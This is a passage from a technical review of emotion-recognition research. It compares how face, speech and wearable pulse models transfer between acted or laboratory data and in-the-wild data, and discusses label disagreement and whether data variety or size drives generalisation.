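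Models transfer better on coarse distinctions between emotions than on fine ones. Yu, Androsov and Yan (2025), in *Exploring the prospects of multimodal large language models for Automated Emotion Recognition*, tested Gemini on CK+, FER-2013, RAF-DB and two datasets of learners. Gemini separated positive from negative emotions well in all five, but had trouble with the emotions specific to learning, which depend more on context.

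Hidden or blurred faces are another weakness. *Face Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested seven models on clips with damaged or missing information, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Flash, had an overall F1 of 0.47. When the details of the face were degraded, removing the sound lowered its score from 0.50 to 0.37, so the model had been using the voice to make up for part of what the face no longer showed.

### What "in the wild" means for a face

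In face datasets, unlike wearable ones, "in the wild" mostly describes the lighting, the camera angle and the source of the picture. The expression may be as deliberate as one posed in a laboratory. SFEW's images show film actors and come from a collection called Acted Facial Expressions in the Wild. Sun and colleagues also used more than 1,000 films for EmoCapCLIP, reasoning that actors vividly imitate spontaneous expressions.

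Keyword searches bring a different bias. RAF-DB's makers searched Flickr for words such as "smile" and "shocked", and FER-2013 began with 184 terms such as "blissful" and "enraged". These searches find faces that someone thought worth describing in such words, and are much less likely to find someone who is mildly annoyed in a meeting. Happy faces make up 39% of RAF-DB's training images and 47% of AffectNet's, and Jamróz and colleagues suspect that this is because people upload happy pictures. Both datasets consist of photographs found by keyword search, so transferring a model from AffectNet to RAF-DB is a smaller step than transferring it to a webcam in an office.

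Annotators usually judge what a face shows from a single image with no context, and even experts often disagree. For one portrait in the benchmark that Hallmen and colleagues used, one psychologist rated relief at 7, the highest possible score, another rated it 3, and two saw none. Across all 40 emotions, the agreement between two experts was only 0.20.

Observers can all agree on what a person is feeling and still be wrong, as Jamróz and colleagues acknowledge. POSTER++'s 92% score on RAF-DB means that it agrees with the dataset's annotators 92% of the time. Its accuracy about feelings could be far lower, because expressions are only weakly linked to feelings. To measure that accuracy, researchers would have to film people in ordinary situations, ask them what they felt, and compare the model's predictions with their answers.

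## Do speech models trained on actors work on natural conversation?

Speech models trained on acted sentences mostly don't work on natural conversation. They classify emotions in spontaneous speech at about chance level or slightly above. Models trained on natural speech are also unreliable on acted emotions, though those results vary more. Arousal ratings transfer much better than emotion categories.

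Much of the gap between a high score on actors and a low one on podcasts is not due to poor transfer, because emotion in natural speech is hard to classify even for models trained on it.

### Acted, elicited and natural speech

Speech researchers call a collection of labelled recordings a corpus. These three are typical of their kinds:

| Corpus | Kind | Speakers | Clips | What the label records |
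| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAVDESS | Acted | 24 | 1,440 | The emotion the actor meant to express |
| IEMOCAP | Elicited | 10 | 10,039 | The emotion listeners perceived |
| MSP-Podcast | Natural | 3,641 | 267,905 | The emotion listeners perceived |

In RAVDESS, professional actors perform scripted lines in eight emotions (*AudioFM*, 2026). EmoDB is a similar German corpus with ten speakers. *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) lists 20 in-house annotators for EmoDB, so its labels don't depend only on which emotions the actors intended.

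IEMOCAP contains about 12 hours of recordings in which pairs of speakers performed some scenes from a script and improvised others. Researchers usually keep only anger, sadness, neutral speech, and happiness merged with excitement. That leaves 5,531 clips and excludes 45% of the corpus.

MSP-Podcast consists of short clips from published podcasts. *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty* (2026) reports that at least five raters hear each clip. They choose a main emotion, may add secondary ones, and rate arousal, valence and dominance from 1 to 7. The emotion with the most votes becomes the label, and the ratings are averaged.

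*VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) sorts 35 corpora by where their labels come from. All seven in-the-wild corpora use what listeners perceived, while 26 of the 28 acted ones include what the speaker meant to express. An actor who tries to sound afraid and fails still gets the label "fear". Nobody asked the podcast speakers what they felt, as with photographs from the web. A model trained on actors and used on podcasts therefore faces a change in what the labels mean as well as in the sound.

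### Tests in both directions

*Cross-Corpus Acoustic Emotion Recognition* (Schuller, Vlasenko and colleagues, 2015) summarises the first large cross-corpus study, which appeared in 2010. The researchers trained support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, on 1,406 features of pitch, loudness and voice quality. They used six corpora in 23 combinations of training and test data, with different sets of emotions and four ways of rescaling the features, which gave 1,820 results.

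On acted Danish speech, the average results were well above chance, and the models separated the easiest pairs of emotions with an error of about 20%, where guessing would give 50%. Results on EmoDB were better still. But on SmartKom, a German corpus of people talking to a computer, the average was only slightly above chance. All the models tested on SmartKom had trained mainly on acted or induced speech. SmartKom is a hard test because its annotators didn't judge by sound alone, and some of the emotions they labelled may not be audible.

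*A Cross-Corpus Study on Speech Emotion Recognition* (2022) used a recurrent neural network to compare transfer from acted to natural English speech with transfer from natural to acted. The natural speech came from MOSEI, a corpus of YouTube videos, and the acted speech came from eNTERFACE and RAVDESS.

| Trained on | eNTERFACE: clips right | RAVDESS: clips right | MOSEI: balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
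| eNTERFACE (acted) | 87% | 24% | 48.5% |
| RAVDESS (acted) | 24% | 58% | 49.4% |
| IEMOCAP (elicited) | 19% | 27% | 49.4% |
| MOSEI (natural) | 35% | 20% | 52.8% |
| Chance | 17% | 17% | 50% |

The paper reports how well each model detected whether each of six emotions was present. In the two acted test sets, the six emotions are equally common and each clip has only one, so those figures can be converted into the share of clips the model got right. This conversion doesn't work for MOSEI, because its clips can have several emotions at once.

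When trained on actors, the network was of no use on MOSEI. But even when trained on MOSEI itself, it reached only 52.8% there, less than three points above chance. It could hardly recognise natural emotions at all, so its failure is weak evidence about actors in particular. In the other direction, training on MOSEI worked better on eNTERFACE than training on RAVDESS did, but gave results barely better than guessing on RAVDESS.

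Newer networks make for a better test. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *EmoBox*, took ten speech networks pretrained on large collections of recordings and trained a small emotion classifier on the output of each. They then moved the classifiers between four corpora, with 240 test clips from each, divided equally among anger, happiness, sadness and neutral speech. Chance is 25%. These are the accuracies with the best network, the encoder of OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper:

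| Tested on | Trained on RAVDESS | Trained on SAVEE | Trained on IEMOCAP | Trained on MELD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAVDESS (acted) | – | 67% | 48% | 41% |
| SAVEE (acted) | 50% | – | 49% | 42% |
| IEMOCAP (elicited) | 38% | 46% | – | 46% |
| MELD (television) | 47% | 36% | 51% | – |

Training on the two acted corpora gave an average of 42% on MELD, and training on MELD gave 41% on the acted corpora. Averaged over all ten networks, accuracy was 32% and 31%. So neither direction is clearly easier, and most networks were close to chance in both.

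MELD's clips come from the sitcom *Friends*, in which actors deliver written lines, so it is a poor substitute for natural conversation, although Ma and colleagues call it spontaneous and Zhang and colleagues count it as in-the-wild. Ma and colleagues also kept only the test clips on which another emotion model agreed with the label. This made the clips unusually clear, and accuracy on unselected clips would probably be lower.

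Training on more natural speech seems to reduce accuracy on acted speech in these tests. On RAVDESS, the Whisper classifier got 67% after training on SAVEE, the other acted corpus, and 41% after training on MELD. The amount of data can't explain the difference, because MELD has 12 hours of speech and SAVEE has half an hour. For faces, by contrast, models trained on web photographs did about as well on posed faces as models trained on other posed faces.

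Adding natural speech to acted training data lowers accuracy less than replacing the acted speech does. When the 2022 study pooled all four corpora, accuracy on RAVDESS stayed at 58% and balanced accuracy on MOSEI rose from 52.8% to 55.0%. Accuracy fell only on eNTERFACE, from 87% to 69%, more because of its sentences than its actors.

### Ratings transfer better than named emotions

*Dawn of the Transformer Era in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Wagner, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned pretrained transformers on 62 hours of MSP-Podcast to predict ratings instead of categories. It then tested the models, without further training, on other podcast clips and on all of IEMOCAP.

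Their metric is the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC). For predictions x and ratings y,

CCC = 2 cov(x, y) / (var(x) + var(y) + (mean(x) − mean(y))²)

Perfect predictions score 1, and a model that always gives the same rating scores 0.

| Model | Rating | MSP-Podcast | IEMOCAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best transformer | Arousal | 0.745 | 0.663 |
| Best transformer | Valence | 0.635 | 0.448 |
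| Older convolutional network | Arousal | 0.658 | 0.431 |
| Older convolutional network | Valence | 0.248 | 0.259 |

The transformer's score fell by 11% for arousal and about 30% for valence, much smaller losses than those for named emotions. Its arousal score of 0.663 is still far above what a model would get without using the voice. This is good evidence that a model trained on podcasts can recognise arousal in acted dialogue.

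Some of the loss may come from differences in scale rather than worse recognition, because CCC also falls when predictions are in the right order but on the wrong scale. If predictions correlate with the ratings at 0.8 and have the right average but only half the spread, the CCC is 0.64. IEMOCAP's raters used a five-point scale and MSP-Podcast's a seven-point one, and the two groups may also have used the ends of their scales differently. Wagner and colleagues didn't train a model on IEMOCAP for comparison, so how much the change of dataset itself reduced accuracy is unknown. They also didn't test a model trained on actors on podcast speech.

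### Words and voice

Valence is the harder rating to predict because people can shout with joy or with rage. Earlier networks, such as the convolutional one in the table, did badly on it. The transformers do much better, but largely because they have learned to use the speaker's words.

Wagner and colleagues tested whether the models relied on words or tone by having a speech synthesiser read out the transcripts of podcast clips, which were available for about 55% of the test set. The synthetic speech kept the words but lost the original speaker's tone. The best transformer still scored 0.426 for valence, compared with 0.635 on the original recordings, which shows that it was using the words. The convolutional network's score fell from 0.248 to zero, so it had been relying on the voice.

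The transformers learned to use the words during emotion training. With the pretrained layers frozen and only the final ones trained, the same transformer scored 0.021 on the synthetic speech. Also giving the best models a transcript didn't improve them, presumably because they already got the information they needed from the audio.

A second experiment, in *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers For Linguistic Knowledge*, varied the wording of synthetic sentences while keeping the voice constant and the tone neutral. Predicted valence changed a great deal with positive and negative wording and with negation, but not with intensifiers such as "very". Predicted arousal didn't change with any of these.

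It is reasonable for a valence model to use the speaker's words, since the raters heard them too, and someone who says "I lost my job" is probably unhappy. But relying on words limits where the model will work. RAVDESS actors say the same lines in every emotion, so the words there don't help the model predict valence. Sarcasm should also mislead it, since the words suggest the wrong emotion.

A change of language should cause problems for the same reason, and the evidence partly supports this. In *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?*, Halmai and Gosztolya (2026) trained a model on 104 hours of English podcasts and tested it on Taiwanese Mandarin recordings from similar sources. On their development data, its correlation with human ratings was about 0.05 to 0.1 lower than that of a model trained on 102 hours of Mandarin, for both arousal and valence. Adding one or two hours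 of Mandarin training data was enough to close the gap for arousal, but valence took about 20 hours.

Valence was difficult to predict even for the model trained on Mandarin. Its correlation on the test set was 0.37 for valence and 0.61 for arousal. Halmai and Gosztolya suspect this is because the underlying network had been pretrained mostly on English.

### Why acted speech is easier

The usual explanation is that actors exaggerate. An actor asked to say a three-second sentence angrily will make sure it sounds angry, while an annoyed podcast host may only speak a little faster. One result from Zhang and colleagues fits this explanation. They tested Qwen2-Audio, an open model that answers questions about recordings, with five prompts. The prompt that instructed it to describe the pitch, loudness and pauses first worked best on 16 of 28 acted corpora but only two of seven in-the-wild ones.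 A second model, Audio Flamingo 3, did worse with that prompt on most corpora of both kinds.

The line between acted and natural speech isn't sharp. *Test-Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) treats IEMOCAP's scripted scenes as acted emotion and its improvised ones as natural, although both are performances. Actors may overact more when reading isolated sentences in a studio than when playing a scene with a partner.

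Fixed sentences create a different problem, most clearly in eNTERFACE. Each emotion has its own five sentences, which every speaker says, so a model can identify the emotion by recognising the sentence, regardless of how the voice sounds. This shortcut works for new speakers in the same corpus but not on other data. The 2022 study gives the repeated sentences as one reason its eNTERFACE model scored 87% on its own corpus. The same model scored 24% on RAVDESS.

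Zhang and colleagues don't discuss this explanation, but their results support it. Telling Qwen2-Audio to write a transcript first lowered its score on most acted corpora, where the words carry no information about emotion. On CREMA-D, its macro-F1 fell from 66% to 20%. But on eNTERFACE, the same instruction raised it from 40% to 60%. The model wasn't trained on eNTERFACE's labels in this test, so it must have been using the meaning of the sentences.

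IEMOCAP has a milder version of the problem. Wagner and colleagues warn that text from its scripted scenes can appear in both the training and test sets, which makes scores within the corpus too optimistic. In small corpora, the same speakers can also appear in both sets. This happens with TESS, which has only two actresses, and the best model in *EmoBox* reached 99.9% accuracy on it.

Studio-quality audio probably matters less than it used to. When Wagner and colleagues added background noise 20 decibels quieter than the speech to their test recordings, the best transformer lost at most 0.036 in CCC on any rating. The loss became serious when the noise was as loud as the speech, reaching 0.28 for valence with non-speech human sounds. That transformer was trained on podcasts and telephone calls, so a model trained only on studio recordings may tolerate noise less well.

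### How well do current models do on natural speech?

Scores on natural speech are low even when models are trained and tested on the same dataset. In *EmoBox*, the best classifier for EmoDB had a balanced accuracy of 93% for seven emotions. The best for MSP-Podcast reached 22% for eight emotions, where chance is 12.5%.

Fine-tuning a larger model helps, but the model still performs worse on in-the-wild speech than on acted speech. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio on each corpus separately, its macro-F1 averaged 66% on acted corpora and 40% on in-the-wild ones. It stayed below 40% on MSP-Podcast despite about 213,000 usable clips, so a shortage of data can't be the main reason for the difference.

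A public challenge at the speech conference Interspeech in 2025 also used MSP-Podcast. The organisers kept the test labels secret, as *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction* (2025) explains, so developers could not tune their models to them. The organisers also left out clips on which the raters could not agree, which made the test easier than real podcasts in this respect.

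Challenge scores are also based on an unusual mix of emotions. The 2024 test set represented all eight emotions equally, according to *MSP-Podcast SER Challenge 2024* (2024). Random guessing would give a macro-F1 of about 12.5%, and always giving the same answer would give about 3%. A balanced test set is a sound way to compare models, but fear and contempt are much rarer in ordinary conversation, so a system with a good challenge score could still produce many false alarms for them.

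Audio-language models such as Qwen2-Audio can also name emotions without any training on the corpus being tested. Zhang and colleagues compared two of them with the trained classifiers from *EmoBox* on 30 corpora, and both did worse than the classifiers on every corpus, even with the best prompt for each. Qwen2-Audio also did worse on natural speech than on acted speech, with a balanced accuracy of 66% on the acted corpus CREMA-D (six emotions, chance 17%) but 29% on a Mandarin podcast corpus (eight emotions, chance 12.5%). The two corpora also differ in language, so acting isn't the only possible cause.

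These scores may overstate the models' ability, since Audio Flamingo 3's training data included IEMOCAP and MELD, and Qwen2-Audio's is undisclosed. Both models have only about seven billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

Building models specifically for voices has not solved the problem either. *VoiceNet* (2026) tested models that match recordings with written descriptions. The largest of its own models scored 0.51 on CREMA-D, where chance is 0.17, and 0.30 on RAVDESS, where chance is 0.13.

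Adding transcripts can make transfer look much better. *M4SER* (2025) combines the voice with the recognised text. After training on MELD, it reached a balanced accuracy of 75.9% on IEMOCAP for four emotions, slightly above the 73.5% that the best *EmoBox* classifier reached after training on IEMOCAP itself. But 30% of IEMOCAP was used to tune the M4SER model, so this was not a test on an unfamiliar corpus. The words spoken in both corpora also often reveal the emotion, so transcripts would not give the same advantage on RAVDESS.

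### When listeners disagree

A model can't match labels perfectly if they depend on which listeners rated the clip. If 60% of all listeners would call a clip angry and 40% would call it sad, five raters drawn at random would produce a majority for "angry" 68% of the time. Even a model that predicted those proportions exactly would choose "angry" and be marked wrong on about a third of such clips. If 80% of listeners heard anger, it would be marked right 94% of the time.

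Disagreement of this kind is common in MSP-Podcast. *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty* measures it with normalised entropy, which is 0 when all the votes go to one emotion and 1 when they spread evenly over all nine categories. The median clip scores between 0.44 and 0.48, depending on the part of the corpus. Five votes split three, one and one would give 0.43. The study classes clips with an entropy above 0.6 as highly uncertain. They make up 20% of the training set and 26% and 34% of two test sets. With five votes, a score above 0.6 means no more than two raters chose the same emotion. These five-vote comparisons are approximate because the study also counts the raters' secondary choices, which spread the votes further.

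Researchers usually discard the most difficult clips. Zhang and colleagues kept about four-fifths of MSP-Podcast after removing clips with no agreed emotion and some others. This raises the highest score a model can reach, but such clips will still occur when the model is used.

Disagreement among listeners probably explains only part of the low scores. Even if every clip were as ambiguous as the one that 60% of listeners call angry, a perfect model would be right about two-thirds of the time, far more often than current models are. A perfect model could score lower on rare emotions such as contempt, which count as much as common ones in macro-F1.

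Averaged ratings are less affected by disagreement between raters, because individual differences partly cancel out. If any two raters' scores correlate at 0.3, the average of five raters has a reliability of 5 × 0.3 / (1 + 4 × 0.3), or 0.68. A model's correlation with that average could then be at most the square root of 0.68, about 0.83. This may be one reason models do better at rating arousal than at naming emotions.

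Another option is to score a model against the full distribution of human raters' votes, to reward it for recognising ambiguous clips. Zhang and colleagues did this by combining an audio-language model's answers to five prompts into one distribution. They report that these distributions align with the human raters', even though the models' single answers are less accurate than those of trained classifiers.

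## Do in-the-wild data help because they are varied, or because there are more of them?

Face models trained on web photographs transfer better than models trained on posed faces. Singh and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about wearables and credit the variety of the data. But in-the-wild datasets tend to be both larger and more varied than laboratory ones, and they often look more like the test data, so we can't tell from a better score alone which of these differences produced it.

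Variety, quantity and resemblance to the target data all seem to matter. Among small face datasets, resemblance appears to matter most, though a very large dataset can make up for a poor match. Experiments that control the amount of data suggest that adding new people and situations helps more than adding recordings of the same ones. Most of those experiments are on related tasks, such as recognising physical activities, so they are indirect evidence about emotion.

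### What each explanation predicts

If web photographs help only because there are hundreds of thousands of them, the same number of posed photographs would help as much.

Web photographs may help because they show so many faces, angles and kinds of light that a model can't rely on the peculiarities of any one of them. Carvalho and Lampinen (2025) argue more generally, in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, that training on naturalistic data changes how a model generalises. If variety is the reason, web photographs should be the better training data for any unfamiliar target, including posed faces.

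Models trained on web photographs may do better on other web photographs because the images look alike and have similar labels. If so, they should lose that advantage when tested on posed faces.

The explanations make different predictions when the training datasets are the same size:

| Explanation | Better training data for in-the-wild targets | Better training data for laboratory targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
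| Size | Neither | Neither |
| Variety | In-the-wild | In-the-wild |
| Resemblance | In-the-wild | Laboratory |

### Film stills and posed portraits

Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't separate size from setting, because all of their in-the-wild datasets are larger than the laboratory ones. This isn't quite true. SFEW, the film stills, has 743 training images, and KDEF, the posed portraits, has 784. Their published accuracies therefore allow a comparison at nearly equal size:

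| Tested on | Trained on SFEW (film stills) | Trained on KDEF (posed) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EmotioNet (in the wild) | **70.5%** | 67.2% |
| RAF-DB (in the wild) | **49.5%** | 40.0% |
| Aff-Wild2 (in the wild) | **34.4%** | 26.5% |
| FER-2013 (in the wild) | **42.0%** | 31.6% |
| AffectNet (in the wild) | 33.3% | **36.2%** |
| JAFFE (laboratory) | 15.5% | **35.5%** |
| GEMEP (laboratory) | **30.8%** | 23.1% |
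| CK+ (laboratory) | 48.2% | **82.3%** |
| Oulu-CASIA (laboratory) | 27.1% | **41.8%** |
| IASLab (laboratory) | 42.4% | **59.0%** |

Training on SFEW gives better results than training on KDEF for four of the five in-the-wild targets, but worse results for four of the five laboratory ones. We would expect this if transfer depends on how closely the training data resemble the target. If it depended on variety, SFEW's film stills, with their changing light and camera angles, should also give better results on posed faces, but there they score 16 points lower on average.

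The evidence for the laboratory half of this result is much stronger than the evidence for the in-the-wild half. When Suresh and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second network, KDEF again did better on four of the five laboratory targets. SFEW did better on only three of the in-the-wild targets, one of them by less than half a point, and the two averages were almost equal. Aff-Wild2 and EmotioNet are also poor tests, because neither model does clearly better on them than always giving the same answer.

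KDEF and SFEW differ in more than setting. KDEF has 112 training images of each expression, while SFEW has 158 happy faces and only 43 disgusted ones. This balance may explain why training on KDEF gave better results on AffectNet, whose test images are also evenly divided among expressions. KDEF's labels are probably more accurate too, since its actors made the expressions on request.

Another two datasets of similar size give a similar result. EmotioNet has 912 training images from the web, and IASLab has 1,152 posed ones. Models trained on EmotioNet did better on three of the five in-the-wild targets they share, while models trained on IASLab did better on four of the five laboratory targets. EmotioNet was at a disadvantage because its training images include no neutral faces.

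Two pairs from one study are not enough to answer the question. A better test would be to train a model on 784 AffectNet photographs, 112 of each expression, and compare it with the KDEF model. The two training sets would then have the same size and mix of expressions.

### How many web photographs is a posed one worth?

A much larger dataset can overcome a lack of resemblance, but it has to be very large. Without AffectNet, the other five in-the-wild datasets have about 55,000 training images between them. The groups of five laboratory datasets have between 2,000 and 3,000. These are the accuracies on posed faces:

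| Tested on | Five laboratory datasets | Five in-the-wild datasets, without AffectNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JAFFE | **48.2%** | 40.0% |
| GEMEP | 23.1% | **35.4%** |
| CK+ | **87.7%** | 78.2% |
| Oulu-CASIA | 55.0% | **58.2%** |
| KDEF | **76.9%** | 64.7% |
| IASLab | **66.5%** | 65.8% |

With about 20 times as many images, the in-the-wild model scored higher on only two of the six targets, and it averaged 57%, against 60% for the other model. It scored higher on the same two targets when Suresh and colleagues used their second network.

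Suresh and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all their transfer results and found that accuracy rises by 10.2 points for every tenfold increase in training data. On that estimate, size alone should have put the in-the-wild model about 14 points ahead, which is very different from the actual result. The estimate probably overstates the effect of size, because the statistical model had no term for setting and nearly all of the large datasets are in the wild.

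Replacing one of the other five with AffectNet raises average accuracy on posed faces from 57% to about 65%, which is better than the laboratory model. Size is the obvious reason, since AffectNet has 227,120 training images. But its images were also collected using 1,250 search terms in six languages, so it may be the most varied of the twelve datasets as well as the largest.

A larger set of comparisons suggests that size alone is not enough for good transfer. Gaya-Morey, Manresa-Yee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Facial Expression Recognition Datasets for Deep Learning*, trained two recent networks on each of 24 face datasets and tested them on the other 23. AffectNet had by far the highest average F1, at 0.61. But two web datasets, ExpW and NHFI, both scored 0.48, although ExpW has 91,793 images and NHFI has only 5,558.

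The posed datasets closest in size to NHFI scored slightly lower. KDEF (4,900 images, counting all camera angles) scored 0.46, RaFD (8,040) scored 0.45, and DDCF (6,366, all of children and teenagers) scored 0.40. This is modest evidence for variety, because 15 of the 24 datasets were recorded under controlled conditions, so the posed datasets should have benefited from resembling more of the others. However, Gaya-Morey and colleagues warn that the web datasets may share photographs, which would raise NHFI's score. The sizes are also approximate, because the team removed profile views before training and several posed datasets contain many.

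At the smallest sizes, posed faces did better. With 210 images each, the posed dataset WSEFEP scored 0.37 and FE-Test, which was hand-picked from the web, scored 0.34.

### Field recordings and hospital recordings

The best-known evidence for wearables comes from Pulse-PPG, a network that turns a stretch of pulse signal into 512 numbers. Saha, Xu and colleagues (2025) pretrained it on unlabelled recordings from 120 people across the United States, who wore a smartwatch during their waking hours for up to 100 days. They also pretrained the same network on hospital recordings and compared the two versions.

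The pretraining has two stages. In the first, a small network learns to fill in a hidden two-second gap in a recording by finding similar pulse shapes elsewhere in it. This network then measures how different two recordings are by how well it can rebuild one from pieces of the other. In the second stage, the main network learns to place recordings close together if this difference is small and far apart if it is large. It compares each recording with others from the same person at different times and with recordings from other people.

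The team tested the network by freezing it and training a simple classifier or regression model on its output, using labelled data from each new task. As in the Augsburg study, only the encoder had to transfer.

| Task | Test data | Constant answer | Hospital pretraining | Field pretraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stress or not (F1) | WESAD, laboratory | 0.41 | 0.80 | **0.88** |
| Stress, baseline, amusement or meditation (F1) | WESAD, laboratory | 0.15 | 0.51 | **0.54** |
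| Stress or not (F1) | Daily life | 0.39 | 0.46 | **0.54** |
| Moving or still (F1) | Daily life | 0.46 | 0.56 | **0.69** |
| Heart rate (average error, beats a minute) | Scripted activities | 19.3 | 18.6 | **8.9** |
| High blood pressure (F1) | Clinic | 0.45 | 0.59 | **0.70** |
| Disturbed breathing in sleep (F1) | Clinic | 0.39 | **0.50** | 0.46 |

Pretraining on field data did better on ten of the eleven tasks, seven of which appear here. Saha and colleagues conclude that exposure to real-world variety makes the network more adaptable.

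The stress results are weaker than they look. The published accuracies on WESAD are consistent with a test set of only 73 one-minute windows, about as many as two participants supply. On that count, the field version classified 65 windows correctly and the hospital version 62. In the four-class task, the hospital version classified 59 of 89 windows correctly and the field version 58. On daily-life data, the field version had an AUROC of 0.57, where chance is 0.5, and retraining the whole network on the stress labels raised this only to 0.59.

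The movement and heart-rate results are more convincing. After hospital pretraining, the heart-rate estimates were hardly better than predicting the average for everyone, probably because hospital patients lie still, while the people in this test were cycling, walking and climbing stairs.

The advantage of the field data could come from the number of hours, about 55,000 compared with about 13,000 for the hospital data. Pretraining on a quarter of the field recordings would show how much of the advantage remains when the hours are roughly equal. The number of people can't explain the advantage, because the hospital data cover 18,210 patients.

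The training method may also favour the field data, because it learns partly from how each person's signal changes over time. The field data contain about 6,900 segments per person, compared with eight per patient in the hospital data. A method that doesn't use changes within a person might benefit less from the field data.

In a second comparison, Saha and colleagues retrained PaPaGei, an earlier model that learns from the shape of individual pulses, on the field data. The retrained model did better than the released version, which had learned from clinical recordings, on five of the six tasks with wearable data but on only one of the five clinical tasks. We would expect this pattern if models do better on data that resemble their training data, but not if variety alone explained the improvement.

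*SIGMA-PPG* (2026), which presents a rival model, reports that Pulse-PPG performed markedly worse on most tasks when it was retrained on SIGMA-PPG's clinical data. So the advantage of field pretraining for this method doesn't depend on one particular hospital dataset, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of resemblance either.

More of the same kind of pulse data helps up to a point. *HiPPT* (2026) reports that results generally improved as the share of its data used for pretraining rose from 10% to 100%. But *Benchmarking Generalist and Specialist Time-Series Foundation Models for PPG-Based Health Assessment* (2025) found that a model pretrained on 40% of a hospital dataset of more than 200 million segments did about as well as one pretrained on all of it.

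### Variety of people

The clearest evidence that variety helps is about the number of people in the data. In *Scaling laws in wearable human activity recognition*, Hoddes, Bijamov and colleagues (2025) used about 1,600 hours of movement data from the phones of 60 people going about their lives. They reduced the data either by keeping all the recordings from a random share of the people or by keeping a random share of everyone's recordings.

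Performance improved more steeply with each added hour when the hours came from new people than when they came from people already included. Both methods end with the same full dataset, so the steeper curve must start lower. The same number of hours therefore gives worse performance when it comes from fewer people. Hoddes and colleagues note that this contradicts an earlier study by Narayanswamy and colleagues, which used minute-by-minute summaries instead of the raw signal.

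In *Inertia-1*, Xu, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained more than 1,000 movement models using data from over 115,000 people. Larger and more diverse pretraining data gave steadier gains than larger networks did. Movement is easier to label than stress, and people differ less in how they walk than in how they react to criticism, so data from more people could help emotion models more than movement models, though neither study tested this.

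For some tasks, training data from a few people may be enough. *ShiftySpeech* (2025) describes synthetic-speech detectors trained on one to ten speakers, with the total number of clips held fixed. Errors on unfamiliar data fell as the number of speakers rose from one to four, but the average error was slightly higher with ten speakers than with four.

The results of Suresh and colleagues provide a rough test for faces. RAF-DB has 9,816 training photographs. Aff-Wild2 has 14,891 training images, but they are frames taken about a second apart from YouTube videos, so the same faces recur. RAF-DB was the better training set for all ten other datasets, by 18 points on average. It was also better for all ten with the second network. Size doesn't explain this, because RAF-DB is a third smaller, and neither does a simple difference in setting, because both datasets come from the web. Repeated faces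 are a likely reason, though the two datasets also had different annotators.

But data from more people don't always produce a better model. Pulse-PPG used data from 120 people and outperformed a model that used data from 18,210 patients. Good transfer to new datasets also doesn't mean that a model works for most individuals. *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025) reports a model that performed well on two unfamiliar datasets, yet its balanced accuracy was above 75% for fewer than 10% of speakers and above 50% for about 60% of them.

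### Variety of situations

Variety in situations also seems to matter, although the evidence is less clear. Pulse-PPG was outperformed only on sleep. Participants took the watch off at night, so the field data had no examples of sleep, and 55,000 hours of waking data didn't make up for that.

The most direct evidence about emotion comes from brain recordings. *FACE* (2025) describes a model that recognises emotion from the brain's electrical activity, using datasets with several trials per person for each emotion. Accuracy fell more when the team removed about half of the trials than it rose when they used three recording sessions per person instead of one. Varied trials therefore seem to help more than repeated sessions. However, removing trials also removed data, so the experiment doesn't hold the amount of data fixed, and the first recordings in any dataset tend to improve accuracy more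 than later ones.

For wearables, this means that a dataset called diverse may vary in only one respect. It might cover fifty people taking the same stress test, or contain data from one person in many situations over 100 days.

*Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* describes laboratory and in-the-wild face datasets as differing mainly in the kind of variability they contain rather than the amount. Many posed datasets, but few web datasets, show the same person making every expression, which helps a model separate the expression from the face.

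### Variety of devices and labels

There is much less evidence that training on many devices helps. Pulse-PPG's field data came from watches and its hospital data from clinical sensors, so the type of device changed along with everything else. In *Inertia-1*, Xu and colleagues found strong gains from combining several motion sensors, but giving a model more sensors at once is different from training it on many makes of watch. None of these experiments varies the number of devices while keeping the people, situations and hours of data the same.

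Variety in how datasets are labelled is more likely to do harm. If one dataset labels people as stressed based on the task they were given and another based on a questionnaire, a model trained on both has to learn two labelling rules with no indication of which applies. When Prajod and colleagues added data from SWELL-KW's office work to data from WESAD's stress test, performance on WESAD fell.

For faces, adding datasets lowered accuracy in one of Suresh and colleagues' experiments. A model trained on CK+ alone classified 38.2% of Aff-Wild2 correctly. When the team added four more laboratory datasets to the training data, accuracy fell to between 26.9% and 35.7%, depending on which four they added.

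The added datasets probably hurt performance because they made neutral faces less common in the training data. Neutral faces make up 28% of CK+'s training images but only about 15% of the combined data, while "neutral" is the most common label in Aff-Wild2, at 41% of the test images. The model trained on the combined data therefore probably predicted "neutral" too rarely. Adding datasets usually helped the second network, so it does not always hurt performance.

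More data from the same sources can also hurt. *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026) describes speech recognisers trained on 80 synthetic voices. Beyond about 50 utterances per voice, adding more didn't improve recognition of similar speech and slightly worsened recognition on a different dataset, perhaps because the recognisers were learning quirks of the software that made the voices.

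### What in-the-wild data cost

Most moments in everyday life are emotionally mild, so a dataset has to be large to contain many strong or rare emotions. Disgust makes up only 1.3% of AffectNet's training images, but those 3,042 photographs are seven times as many as the disgusted faces in the six laboratory datasets of Suresh and colleagues combined. SFEW is similarly uneven but small, with 43 disgusted faces, fewer than half as many as KDEF. Uneven classes therefore do the most harm in small datasets, which may be another reason why in-the-wild data seem to help only in large quantities.

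A stress test gives researchers ten minutes of data on fairly strong stress from every participant. They may have to record daily life for weeks to get as much data, and they still need wearers to report when they were stressed.

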